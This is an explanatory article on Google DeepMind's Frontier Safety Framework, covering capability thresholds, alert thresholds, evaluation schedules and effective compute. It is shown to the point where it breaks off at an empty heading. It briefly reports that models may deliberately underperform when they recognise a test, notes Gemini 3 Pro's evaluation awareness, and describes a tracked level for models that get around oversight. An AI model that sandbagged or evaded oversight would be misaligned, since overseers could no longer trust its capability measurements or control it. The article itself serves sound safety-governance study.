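# Alert thresholds and evaluation timing in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

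## What the Framework is and where early warning fits in it

The Frontier Safety Framework (the Framework) is a set of protocols that Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, uses to detect and manage severe risks from its most capable AI models. It applies to "frontier" models, those whose reasoning and ability to act on their own come close to or exceed those of Google's other models, which in practice means the leading members of the Gemini family. The Framework is a company policy, so Google DeepMind chooses which dangers to look for, runs the tests, sometimes with outside help, and decides what to do about the results. Google DeepMind adopted the first version in May 2024, becoming the third frontier developer with such a policy, after Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 review by a member of the Centre for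 the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

The policy works through capability thresholds. For each kind of severe harm, Google DeepMind describes how capable a model would have to be to contribute to it, tests its models against that description, and adds safeguards when a model meets it. Because safeguards take time to build and a test only measures the model as it is that day, the company also sets a lower alert threshold, which a model should reach while there is still time to prepare. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, promised to test often enough "that we have notice before that threshold is reached", meaning the capability threshold. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal for testing general-purpose models for extreme risks, which DeepMind researchers wrote with colleagues from universities and other AI companies. The company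 outlined the proposal in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*.

### Why a developer tests, and tests again

General-purpose models acquire their abilities in training, which developers can steer only imperfectly. Google DeepMind argued in 2023 that future models may therefore learn dangerous skills by default, such as attacking computer networks or helping someone design a weapon. Developers cannot identify these skills from a model's design, so they have to test how it performs on tasks.

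One round of tests is not enough, because the model keeps changing. Developers continue training it with more data and computing power. They also fine-tune it, training it further on narrower material so that it follows instructions, writes better code or reasons for longer. Along the way they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, any of which may end up in a product. A model can also become more capable without further training if someone improves its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools or run programs. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* therefore included in a model's capabilities whatever it could do after any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding.

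New models can also follow each other quickly. In autumn 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after it made Gemini 4 Argon widely available, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Google's roundup *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) includes two more Gemini 4 models, Neon and Hydrogen.

A model can be below a danger level when it is tested and above it some weeks later, and nobody will know unless it is tested again. Google DeepMind states in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that after a material change in capability, its earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable may no longer hold. Continuous testing would close this gap, but a laboratory can hardly repeat a full assessment for every checkpoint. Each one is slow because it draws on tests of specific attack scenarios, expert judgement and sometimes outside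 evaluators.

### What counts as a danger level

Google DeepMind defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as a capability level at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, the company uses threat modelling to identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to such harm, then determines the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to contribute to it.

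For example, a model is at Cyber Uplift Level 1 under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version, if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person or group could do without it. Version 3.1 uses a world without generative AI as the baseline.

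That wording is abstract, but the older definition in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) helps explain it. Under that definition, a model reached the level if it could cut the overall cost or resources of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with using the AI tools of 2024. Examples included stealing or deleting sensitive information at a well-defended organisation, and causing predictable, large-scale effects on critical national infrastructure. The fear was that fairly well-resourced attackers could then afford to strike such targets much more often.

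The new definition drops the tenfold figure and ties the level directly to harm, which is the policy's concern. But testers no longer have a number to compare results with, so more depends on judging how a score on a hacking test relates to real-world damage.

A model that reaches a CCL has not necessarily harmed anyone, and Google may still release it. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind described its CCLs as conservative and said it was unclear how far they would translate into harm in real settings. Once a model reaches a CCL, however, the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough before releasing it.

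### The parts of the early warning

Google DeepMind uses early warning evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, to judge how close a model is to a CCL. In the cyber domain, for instance, testers might ask a model to break into a practice network. The result is of little use unless they bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning, a process called elicitation. Poor elicitation gives a low score that makes the model look safer than it is, since an attacker may try harder than the testers did. Google DeepMind acknowledges this problem in version 3.1 and gives it as a reason for conservative evaluations.

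The alert threshold is a point below a CCL. Once a model reaches it, Google DeepMind may have a model at the CCL before the next full assessment. The capability gap between the two points is the safety buffer. It has to be at least as large as the progress that can happen between assessments, so if progress speeds up, the company must lower the alert threshold or test more often.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company decides on a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards, but if the model is still far from the CCL and the risk remains acceptable, the plan may include changing the threshold.

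Version 3.1 also introduced the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a lower capability level for risks that are significant but not severe. TCLs and alert thresholds both lie below a CCL, but the *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* review distinguishes them. An alert threshold indicates that a model may be approaching a CCL, whereas reaching a TCL itself requires an assessment and proportionate mitigations.

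### From threat model to release

With Cyber Uplift Level 1 as the example, the process in version 3.1 runs in this order:

1. Google DeepMind builds a threat model, a description of how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm. A criminal group that attacks a power grid would be one such scenario.
2. From the scenario it derives the CCL, the least that a model would have to be capable of to make the harm more likely or worse.
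3. Before a new frontier model's first release outside Google, the company runs early warning evaluations on it.
4. It compares the results, together with expert opinion and other evidence, with the alert threshold.
5. If the model has reached the threshold, the company looks more closely at how near the model is to the CCL and what risk it poses, and brings in outside experts where it sees a need.
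6. It draws up a response plan and applies it.
7. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and the model can go out.

The safeguards in step 6 come in two kinds. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone who steals them can remove the protections Google trained into the model. Deployment mitigations limit what users can do with the released model, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and acting against accounts that abuse it.

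For Cyber Uplift Level 1, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-government attackers to the second level of a scale by the research institute RAND. The additions may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock incident response. A company without these measures cannot put them in place in a week, which is the practical reason for a warning before a model reaches the CCL.

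The decision in step 7 depends on whether the model has reached a CCL or TCL. If it has reached neither, the Framework counts it as acceptable. If it has reached a CCL, the company also needs a safety case, a reviewable argument that the severe risks tied to that CCL have been reduced to an acceptable level. An alert alone therefore does not stop a release. A model above the alert threshold but below every CCL and TCL is still formally acceptable, and the alert's value depends on how the company uses the time it gains. It is less clear who makes the decision. The GovAI reviewer objects that the governance section in version 3.1 omits who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

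### The risk domains in version 3.1

Version 3.1 has four risk domains, with five CCLs and two TCLs among them. Three of the domains concern misuse, meaning harm that people do with a model's help:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk is about models that help someone develop, prepare or carry out an attack with such materials. The CCL covers uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale. The TCL covers the same actors where the attacks could do significant but not severe harm.
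- Cyber risk is about help with cyberattacks, and Cyber Uplift Level 1 is its only CCL.
- Harmful manipulation is about models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Research on this is young, and Google DeepMind still labels the CCL exploratory.

The fourth domain, machine-learning research and misalignment, covers threats that depend less on malicious users. Models could speed up AI research until society can no longer manage the risks, or they could be misaligned and pursue ends that their developers did not intend. The lower CCL applies when use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The higher one applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. This domain also has a TCL, Stealth and Situational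 Awareness, for models so good at working out their own circumstances and getting around basic oversight that the company can no longer rule out that they will significantly undermine human control.

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary from October 2026, Zvi calls these four categories "a highly reasonable list". The list has changed over time. In 2024 the domains were autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In version 2.0 Google DeepMind dropped autonomy, widened biosecurity to CBRN and added an exploratory part on deceptive alignment, its term then for AI systems that purposefully undermine human control. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that version 3.0 would add harmful manipulation and define the CCLs more sharply. Version 3.1 merged misalignment with machine-learning research. Because of these changes, an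 alert from early 2025 and one from late 2026 may refer to different danger levels, which needs checking before the two are compared.

### The four versions

Google DeepMind lists four versions of the Framework on its website, and the rules on testing and alerts changed in each. "Effective compute" in the first row combines training compute, model size, data and algorithmic progress into one measure.

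| Version | Date | Testing | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Periodic, with the aim of a round for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | A "pass" on a set of early warning evaluations leads to a response plan |
| Version 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | "Regularly" for the most powerful models, with no fixed interval | The term "alert threshold" replaces the "pass" condition, and governance bodies approve the response plan |
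| Version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A risk assessment for the first external release, and another after a material gain in capability | For machine-learning research, the threshold may rest on the company's own rate of progress instead of test scores |
| Version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | A critical capability assessment before the first external release; a lighter material capability change assessment helps determine whether later versions need another | In every domain, thresholds may draw on expert opinion and other evidence as well as test results; TCLs are new |

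Over two years, Google DeepMind moved from an evaluation schedule measured in compute and months to one based on releases and changes in capability.

Version 3.1 still appears to be current. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found on 23 September that it was the newest version on Google DeepMind's list. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, includes assessments against both CCLs and TCLs, so the company was still using the new levels then. There is no sign of a newer version up to early December 2026. Google DeepMind has committed to a review at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the Framework is no longer adequate.

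## The 2024 schedule: every sixfold rise in compute and every three months

Only version 1.0 of the Framework had a numerical schedule for testing. Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that it was "aiming to evaluate our models every 6x in effective compute" and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A model was due for new tests once its effective compute had grown sixfold since the last round or it had gone through three months of fine-tuning, whichever came first.

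The schedule seemed to leave out models already in use, which can improve through better prompts and scaffolding without fine-tuning. When Stein-Perlman (2024) pointed this out in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, a senior DeepMind staff member replied that the wording was poor and that the three months should cover such improvements too. On that reading, DeepMind would test a released model about every three months even if nobody trained it further.

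Stein-Perlman's larger complaint was about the phrase "we are aiming". In version 1.0, Google DeepMind often used the word "aim" but never "commit". Stein-Perlman thought the testing plans were reasonable but gave the company little credit for non-binding plans. The staff member replied that Google DeepMind preferred to try the Framework out first because the science was at an early stage. Later events gave the complaint some support, since Google DeepMind had aimed to have the Framework in place by early 2025 but removed both intervals that February. In the press, Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, found the document light on technical detail and doubted that anyone knew whether the technology to make it work existed yet.

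Anthropic's earlier policy set a firm three-month testing interval, which the company found hard to keep. Anthropic (2026) lists a round of tests that ended three days late among its lapses under that policy. The company also found that the short interval led its teams to test more often but less thoroughly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) instead called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that trigger and requires a risk report every three to six months.

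### What effective compute measures

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. More compute generally makes a model more capable, and researchers describe this relationship with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. But developers also keep finding better algorithms and data, which let a model reach the same performance with less compute.

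In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, Anson Ho defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a laboratory doubles its training compute and also finds methods that need only a third as many operations for the same result, its effective compute grows 2 × 3 = 6 times, and a new round of tests would be due under version 1.0.

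Google DeepMind roughly estimated that a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large, but cautioned that there is no direct relationship between the two. The upper figure follows from a common rule for using compute efficiently, which is to enlarge the model and its training data by the same factor. Because training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, each then grows with the square root of compute, and the square root of 6 is 2.45. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) would grow to about 245 billion. The lower figure would fit a case in which model and data both double, which takes four times the compute, and better algorithms supply the remaining factor of 1.5.

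Effective compute is hard to measure. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that it is a relative measure, which depends on the choice of a reference model and a performance metric. Researchers do not agree on which metric to use, or on when in a model's life cycle to measure it. One candidate is test loss, the model's error in predicting text it has not seen, which falls smoothly as compute grows but may reveal little about real-world effects. Scores on dangerous-capability tests relate more directly to the risk, but they are harder to obtain and can jump suddenly.

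Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of data from relevant fields such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. Google DeepMind did not specify a method in version 1.0. Outsiders therefore could not check when a Gemini model's effective compute had risen sixfold, though they could track the three-month interval.

### The safety buffer and the lead it gives

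Google DeepMind set the size of the safety buffer in a footnote. It would choose early warning evaluations that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of reaching the CCL. Passing is a bad sign because it means the model has completed a dangerous task.

Suppose that a model reaches the CCL at an effective compute of C. Under the footnote's rule, it must already pass the evaluations at C/6, so the alert threshold must be C/6 or lower. Let C be 600 units and the threshold 100, the highest the rule allows. The model sets off no alert when the company tests it at 99 units. The next test comes after a sixfold rise, at 594 units, and the model sets off the alert. The warning comes before the CCL, as intended, but the model needs only 1% more effective compute to reach it. If effective compute grows tenfold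 a year, that takes less than two days.

This is the worst case. If the company tests the model at exactly 100 units, the alert leaves the full factor of six. If the timing of tests is random relative to the threshold, the lead is as likely to be above as below a factor of 2.45, again the square root of 6. The rule therefore guarantees that the alert comes before the CCL, but not how long before.

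A company that needs a minimum lead has to lower the alert threshold. If it wants compute to have at least a factor of L left to grow when the alert is triggered, it must set the threshold at C/(6L). With L = 2, the threshold in the example falls from 100 units to 50. A model tested at 49 units doesn't trigger the alert and is next tested at 294, when its compute must still slightly more than double to reach 600. At tenfold growth a year, a doubling takes about three and a half months.

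The drawback is that some alerts come very early. A model tested at exactly 50 units is a factor of 12 below the CCL, which at the same rate is about 13 months away. The company may then spend a year preparing for a distant danger, or conclude that its alerts are premature and stop taking them seriously.

Testing more often gives the same lead without the earlier alerts. If the company leaves the threshold at 100 units but tests at every threefold rise, the model that falls just short of it at 99 units is next tested at 297. This takes about 60% more rounds of testing. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a more targeted option. If a model came out just below a danger threshold, the responsible officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold rise until stronger safeguards were in place. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had no special rule for near misses, though it allowed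 for a hold on development if safeguards were not ready in time.

The same reasoning applies to the three-month interval, except that the interval and the desired lead are added rather than multiplied. An alert threshold three months of fine-tuning below the CCL can leave almost no lead, and guaranteeing a two-month lead requires a threshold five months below the CCL.

A model can also gain almost a factor of six in effective compute and almost three months of fine-tuning without triggering a test under either condition. If the gains add up, the model has advanced by more than either buffer covers alone, and it could pass both the alert threshold and the CCL between two tests. Google DeepMind joined the two distances with "or" in the footnote and did not discuss the combination.

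### How long a sixfold rise takes

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a sixfold rise takes 12 × ln 6 / ln g months. The result depends on two growth rates, only one of which is well known.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold.

Estimates of efficiency vary much more. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported on a study in which the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives two further estimates, of about threefold and fourfold a year. Ho argues that existing estimates do not fully capture post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's main training run. In an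 estimate for Epoch AI that includes post-training, his best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

Some estimates are higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a rate of 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. This is how fast models with less compute match capabilities that others have already reached, so it may overstate how fast a leading laboratory advances.

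The table combines these figures. Its last column is the minimum lead with L = 2.

| Growth in effective compute | What the rate assumes | Time for a sixfold rise | Time for a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | Training compute alone, at the rate in Heim and Koessler | 15.5 months | 6.0 months |
| 5x a year | Training compute alone, at the current rate from Epoch AI | 13.4 months | 5.2 months |
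| 10x a year | Compute 5x, efficiency 2x | 9.3 months | 3.6 months |
| 15x a year | Compute 5x, efficiency 3x | 7.9 months | 3.1 months |
| 50x a year | Compute 5x, efficiency 10x | 5.5 months | 2.1 months |
| 250x a year | Compute 5x, efficiency 50x | 3.9 months | 1.5 months |

On the day of release, Albergotti described the trigger as a sixfold rise in the computing power used for training. By that measure, a round of tests would now be due after a little more than a year. Counting efficiency gains as well, at Ho's best guess, shortens the interval to five and a half months.

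At every rate in the table, the three-month interval ends before effective compute has risen sixfold. For the sixfold rise to come first, effective compute would have to grow more than sixfold every three months, or about 1,300-fold in a year. So for a model under continuous fine-tuning, the three-month rule determined when evaluations were due, and the compute rule added little.

The compute rule mattered more for new models. The three-month interval applied to fine-tuning, so it did not obviously cover pre-training, the main training run. Compute also builds up quickly within a run. If a 90-day run uses compute at a steady rate, it passes a sixth of its total on day 15, and the last sixfold rise takes the remaining 75 days. If the model would reach the CCL at the end of the run, the alert threshold falls on day 15. A test on day 14 would miss it, and the next would come on day 84, six days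 before the model reached the CCL.

Google DeepMind did not specify in version 1.0 whether it would test unfinished models in this way. If it tested only finished ones, it could easily have gone longer between tests than its own schedule allowed. Two sixfold rises make a 36-fold increase, so if compute grew fiftyfold a year, more than two such rises would pass between models finished a year apart.

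All of these conversions treat compute and efficiency as separate factors, but they may not be. Researchers had estimated that algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations in small models and surveyed the rest, but could account for a gain of less than 100 times. Their scaling experiments indicate that much of the difference comes from algorithms that help more as training runs get larger.

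In an example Ho takes from their work, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. A laboratory that measured the gain at the smaller scale and applied it at the larger one would underestimate it by a factor of four, an error nearly as large as the sixfold rise the laboratory was trying to measure.

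### Finding the danger level

The company does not know C, the effective compute at which a model will reach the CCL, although the arithmetic so far assumes that it does. One CCL in version 1.0 was the ability to enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe cyberattacks, such as ones that disrupt critical national infrastructure. That description does not specify an amount of compute, and the company can be sure of the amount only after a model has reached the CCL.

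A moderate error in estimating the CCL is enough to defeat the buffer. In the example, the company expects the CCL at 600 units of effective compute and sets its alert threshold at 100. If the CCL is actually at 200, a model tested at 99 units does not trigger the alert and passes the CCL before its next test at 594 units, almost three times the CCL. Lowering the threshold to 50 only partly solves the problem, because the alert could still come as late as 294 units. The factor L has to cover errors in C as well as time to prepare, and a factor of two is small for both.

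DeepMind's researchers knew that their tests were not yet precise enough for this. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk given after the Framework came out, one of them called the link between the tests and the threats "very rough". The hacking tests, for instance, used puzzles that people had designed for entertainment and training. The speaker added that very little work was under way on measuring the "time to trigger", meaning how long until a model that fails a test today can pass it.

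The company had some early ideas that together would estimate how much help a model still needs to complete a task, in bits of information. Researchers could split the task into smaller steps and use these to estimate how likely the model was to complete the whole. They could let a human choose the best of several options at each step, or show the model a human solution and measure the probability the model assigned to it. The company hoped the estimate would fall steadily from model to model, so that researchers could extend the trend to the point where a model needs no help. This would predict when a model passes the test, but someone would still have to judge how far the test lies below the CCL.

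Anthropic's first policy also contained a sixfold buffer, so its record is the best evidence on whether one was practical. In October 2024 the company disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer. It said its techniques could not confidently predict capabilities that far ahead, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but it removed the figure from its policy because it judged the science of evaluations too immature to set a precise buffer.

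Google DeepMind can follow its rule without knowing C. It can choose tests so easy that any model remotely near the CCL would pass them, and treat a pass as a reason to look more closely. This makes false alarms common but requires much less scientific understanding. Version 1.0 allowed this approach, since Google DeepMind only had to be confident that the model would pass early enough. But Stein-Perlman noted at the time that the company had published nothing on how it would turn the CCLs into concrete warning signs, so readers could not tell how cautious the tests would be.

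### Gains that training compute misses

The compute rule works best if models improve mainly through larger training runs. By 2024 there were already strong reasons to doubt that they did. Heim and Koessler report that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute used for pre-training. In the running example, a model at 99 units with a new technique worth a fivefold increase would perform like one at 495, just short of the CCL. A technique worth a 20-fold increase would take it to 1,980, more than three times the CCL.

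Effective compute could in principle include such gains as algorithmic progress, but the tools for measuring it come from pre-training. Heim and Koessler note that established scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute. Anthropic likewise planned to track effective compute during pre-training, and it counted later improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for them. Google DeepMind's three-month interval served the same purpose. It was a reasonable stopgap, but it relied on progress being roughly equal from one quarter to the next.

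That assumption soon became less reliable. In September 2024, four months after version 1.0, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best score on Epoch AI's general capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. The rise has been steady, but a buffer that covered three months of progress at the old rate would cover only about five or six weeks at the new one.

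Training compute gave little warning of the change. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A schedule based on raw training compute would not have required new tests. Reasoning models also gain from inference-time compute, the computing power they use while answering. A user who lets a model think for longer, or try a task many times, can get better results without any change in its training compute.

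Heim and Koessler partly defend the use of compute. They expected post-training to keep improving models step by step, but thought it unlikely to make a model more capable than others pre-trained with many times as much compute. Some techniques also work better on larger models. This supports using compute as a rough guide to which models deserve attention, as they proposed for regulators. Even for this purpose, they suggested that regulators could add a margin of about a factor of ten for future post-training improvements, which is more than Google DeepMind's entire buffer.

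A single measure also doesn't show differences between domains. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. Two models with the same effective compute could likewise be at different distances from a cyber CCL, and a model's scores can jump in only one domain, as Gemini's later did in cybersecurity.

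Before DeepMind published the first revision of the schedule, it had seen test scores rise quickly. *Dangerous Capability Evals* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came two or three months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, scored about 20% higher on most of the company's dangerous-capability tests. Researchers then used better elicitation to draw more out of the models, which raised scores by roughly another 30% within a few weeks. This gain was larger than the one between models, and it could easily have happened between two rounds of tests.

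## How an alert threshold is defined and set

The alert threshold has had the same purpose in every version of the Framework, but Google DeepMind has changed how it defines the threshold. In 2024 it was a condition on a set of tests, but by 2026 it had become a judgement that may draw on tests.

### The wording from version 1.0 to version 3.1

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind set a "pass" condition for a set of early warning evaluations. It did not name the tests, give the pass mark, or say whether a model had to pass all of them. But it did fix the size of the buffer, so once a model had reached a CCL, anyone with the training records could have checked whether its predecessors within that buffer had already passed.

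Version 2.0 introduced the term "alert threshold" and dropped the fixed buffer. The threshold was still tied to a specific set of tests, so in principle a test result could still be compared with a limit. But Google DeepMind now required only that the buffer be "adequate" and didn't define the word, so an alert either a week or a year before a model reached the CCL would have met the definition.

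Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5*, a technical report from the time of the framework's version 2.0, describes alert thresholds "set significantly below the actual CCLs", so that if a frontier model stayed under one, models were unlikely to reach the CCL before the next regular tests. This assumes that capabilities grow without large sudden jumps, which the company calls approximate continuity.

In version 3.0, the alert threshold flags that a model may reach a CCL before the next risk assessment, whereas earlier versions referred to the next run of the tests. Google DeepMind ties these assessments to releases and capability gains, so the buffer has to cover an interval of unknown length.

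Version 3.0 allowed Google DeepMind to set the alert threshold for machine-learning research without test scores, and version 3.1 allows this in every domain. Alert thresholds "may draw on" evaluation results, expert assessments and other information, so the wording does not require test scores. According to the glossary, Google DeepMind sets these thresholds "marginally earlier than our CCLs". They exist only for CCLs, so there is no equivalent warning before a model reaches a TCL.

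"Significantly below" and "marginally earlier" are hard to reconcile, and the company has not quantified either. If the buffer has shrunk, recent progress suggests that it is too small. On one set of 12 hard hacking challenges, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 11. A threshold one or two challenges below the danger level would not have covered that jump unless the company had also tested several times in between. The glossary may just be loosely worded, since the main text of version 3.1 keeps the old purpose, but outsiders cannot tell.

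### From a capability to a score

Before setting a threshold on a test, Google DeepMind has to decide what the test represents. In the cyber domain, it started from real attacks. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's study of more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. The company split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. One or two experts per attack estimated what each phase had cost, and the company estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

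Such estimates help translate a test result into a change in risk. Suppose that breaking into the target accounts for 60% of an attack's cost and a model automates that phase completely. The attacker still has to pay the other 40%, so the attack becomes 2.5 times cheaper. Version 2.0 set the cyber uplift CCL at a tenfold reduction, which would require a model to remove 90% of the total cost. A model can therefore score high on one skill and still be well short of the CCL.

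Google DeepMind's older hacking tests did not measure uplift well. They were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a simulated server to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Poor results could rule out a fully automated attack, but Google DeepMind noted that a model that failed might still speed up a human attacker in phases the exercises did not cover. The company therefore built a "key skills" benchmark to measure uplift, with challenges in reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and staying hidden. The 12 hard challenges come from this benchmark.

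The company tested AI research ability with five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a public benchmark of machine-learning engineering problems that take a human expert several hours. It left out the other two because they need internet access. It set the alert threshold at an average score above human performance. It reasoned that short tasks requiring little background knowledge are unusually easy for AI systems, so matching people on them is weak evidence that a system could automate a research team. The higher threshold corrects for the test's lack of realism, and the size of that correction is a matter of judgement.

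No single score would be enough in the CBRN domain. The company uses multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and red-teaming, in which experts try to extract harmful help from the model. It regards the knowledge tested by the multiple-choice questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, and leaves the overall conclusion to experts.

Google DeepMind also has to decide which successes count. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 hard challenges, but it used an unintended shortcut on two of them. Google DeepMind counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them in the intended way. Excluding them would have reduced the total to nine.

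### False alarms and late alarms

Wherever the company sets the threshold, it will make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is an alert given when no model will reach the CCL before the next assessment. In a late alarm, the model stays below the threshold, but a model has already reached the CCL by the next assessment.

In an invented example, a company carries out 100 assessments with a test of 20 challenges. After 20 of these assessments, a model reaches the CCL before the next assessment, but after the other 80, none does.

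| Alert threshold (invented) | Correct alerts | Late alarms | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 challenges solved | 19 | 1 | 32 | 37% |
| 12 challenges solved | 16 | 4 | 12 | 57% |
| 16 challenges solved | 10 | 10 | 2 | 83% |

The best threshold depends on how much worse a late alarm is than a false one. If it is more than about seven times as bad, the company should set the threshold at 8, even though most of its alarms will then be false. If it is less than 1.7 times as bad, the best threshold is 16, and between those ratios it is 12. A false alarm takes staff time and may lead the company to add safeguards before they are needed. A late alarm leaves the company with a dangerous model and no preparations, which is a reason to set a low threshold and tolerate false alarms when the potential harm is severe.

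Moving the threshold on the same test reduces one type of error but increases the other. A better test would reduce both, because it would separate the two groups of models more clearly.

### Repeated attempts and elicitation

A score also depends on how hard the testers try. Google DeepMind counts a hacking challenge as solved if at least one of many attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

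If p is 2%, that chance is 18% for ten attempts, 64% for 50, 87% for 100 and 98% for 200. On 12 such challenges, the model would solve about two with ten attempts at each, eight with 50 and almost all 12 with 200. A threshold of "six out of 12" therefore means little without the number of attempts.

Allowing many attempts makes the estimate of a model's success rate more precise. Ten failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 26%, whereas 75 failures lower that limit to about 4%. Many attempts can also be realistic, because attackers can often retry. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer loses little by failing 199 times. But an intruder in a monitored network may be caught on the second try, so for tasks like this, counting one success in many attempts overstates the danger.

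Google DeepMind applies a similar rule to RE-Bench, taking the best of 16 two-hour runs for most tasks. For one task it uses the average, because the model cannot see its score there and so could not pick out its best run.

Google DeepMind lists 10 to 30 attempts on the hacking challenges for the Gemini 2.0 models, 200 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75 for Gemini 3 Pro. The earlier Gemini 2.5 report gave 30 to 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same six hard challenges solved. Extra attempts are therefore unlikely to explain why Gemini 3 Pro did so much better. But it had web search, additional tools and more steps per attempt, while the other models had to stop after 40 steps. The company acknowledges that these differences prevent a strict comparison and says it would rather measure the newest models accurately than keep the conditions constant.

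That is a sensible priority for safety, but it changes the effect of a fixed threshold. If better elicitation adds four solved challenges to every model in the invented example, a threshold of 12 behaves as a threshold of 8 did before. Late alarms fall from four to one, and false alarms rise from 12 to 32. The company then has to decide whether to raise the threshold or accept the more cautious setting. Version 3.1 adds inference compute to the kinds of help that models should get in tests, so the company will keep facing this decision.

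Other errors lower scores. A broken tool or a faulty test environment can make a capable model fail, and Google DeepMind searched its transcripts for 12 such problems. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. In some transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro showed that it knew it was in an artificial environment, but the company found no case of deliberate underperformance. Zvi reports that such awareness is much higher in Gemini 4 Argon, with mixed evidence on how much it affects the results. If these errors cause every model to fail four more challenges in the invented example, the threshold of 12 would have the same effect as a threshold of 16, and late alarms would rise from four to ten.

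### The margin for error

Measurement errors need a separate allowance, or they use up the time that the safety buffer is meant to provide. Google DeepMind says it includes a safety margin for the limits of its threat models and tests when it decides whether a model has reached a CCL. If it cannot rule out that the model is at the CCL, it says so and applies mitigations accordingly. The company has not said how large this margin is or whether its alert thresholds also include one.

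The two ideas have since become harder to tell apart. In a passage that Zvi quotes from the Gemini 4 Argon report, the company says it cannot rule out that the model is "approaching" several capability thresholds, including two CCLs. An alert threshold is meant to detect a model that is approaching a CCL, but the company had used "cannot rule out" for a model that might already have reached one. That sentence alone does not make clear whether Argon is approaching the two CCLs or may already have reached them.

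### Changing the threshold when progress speeds up

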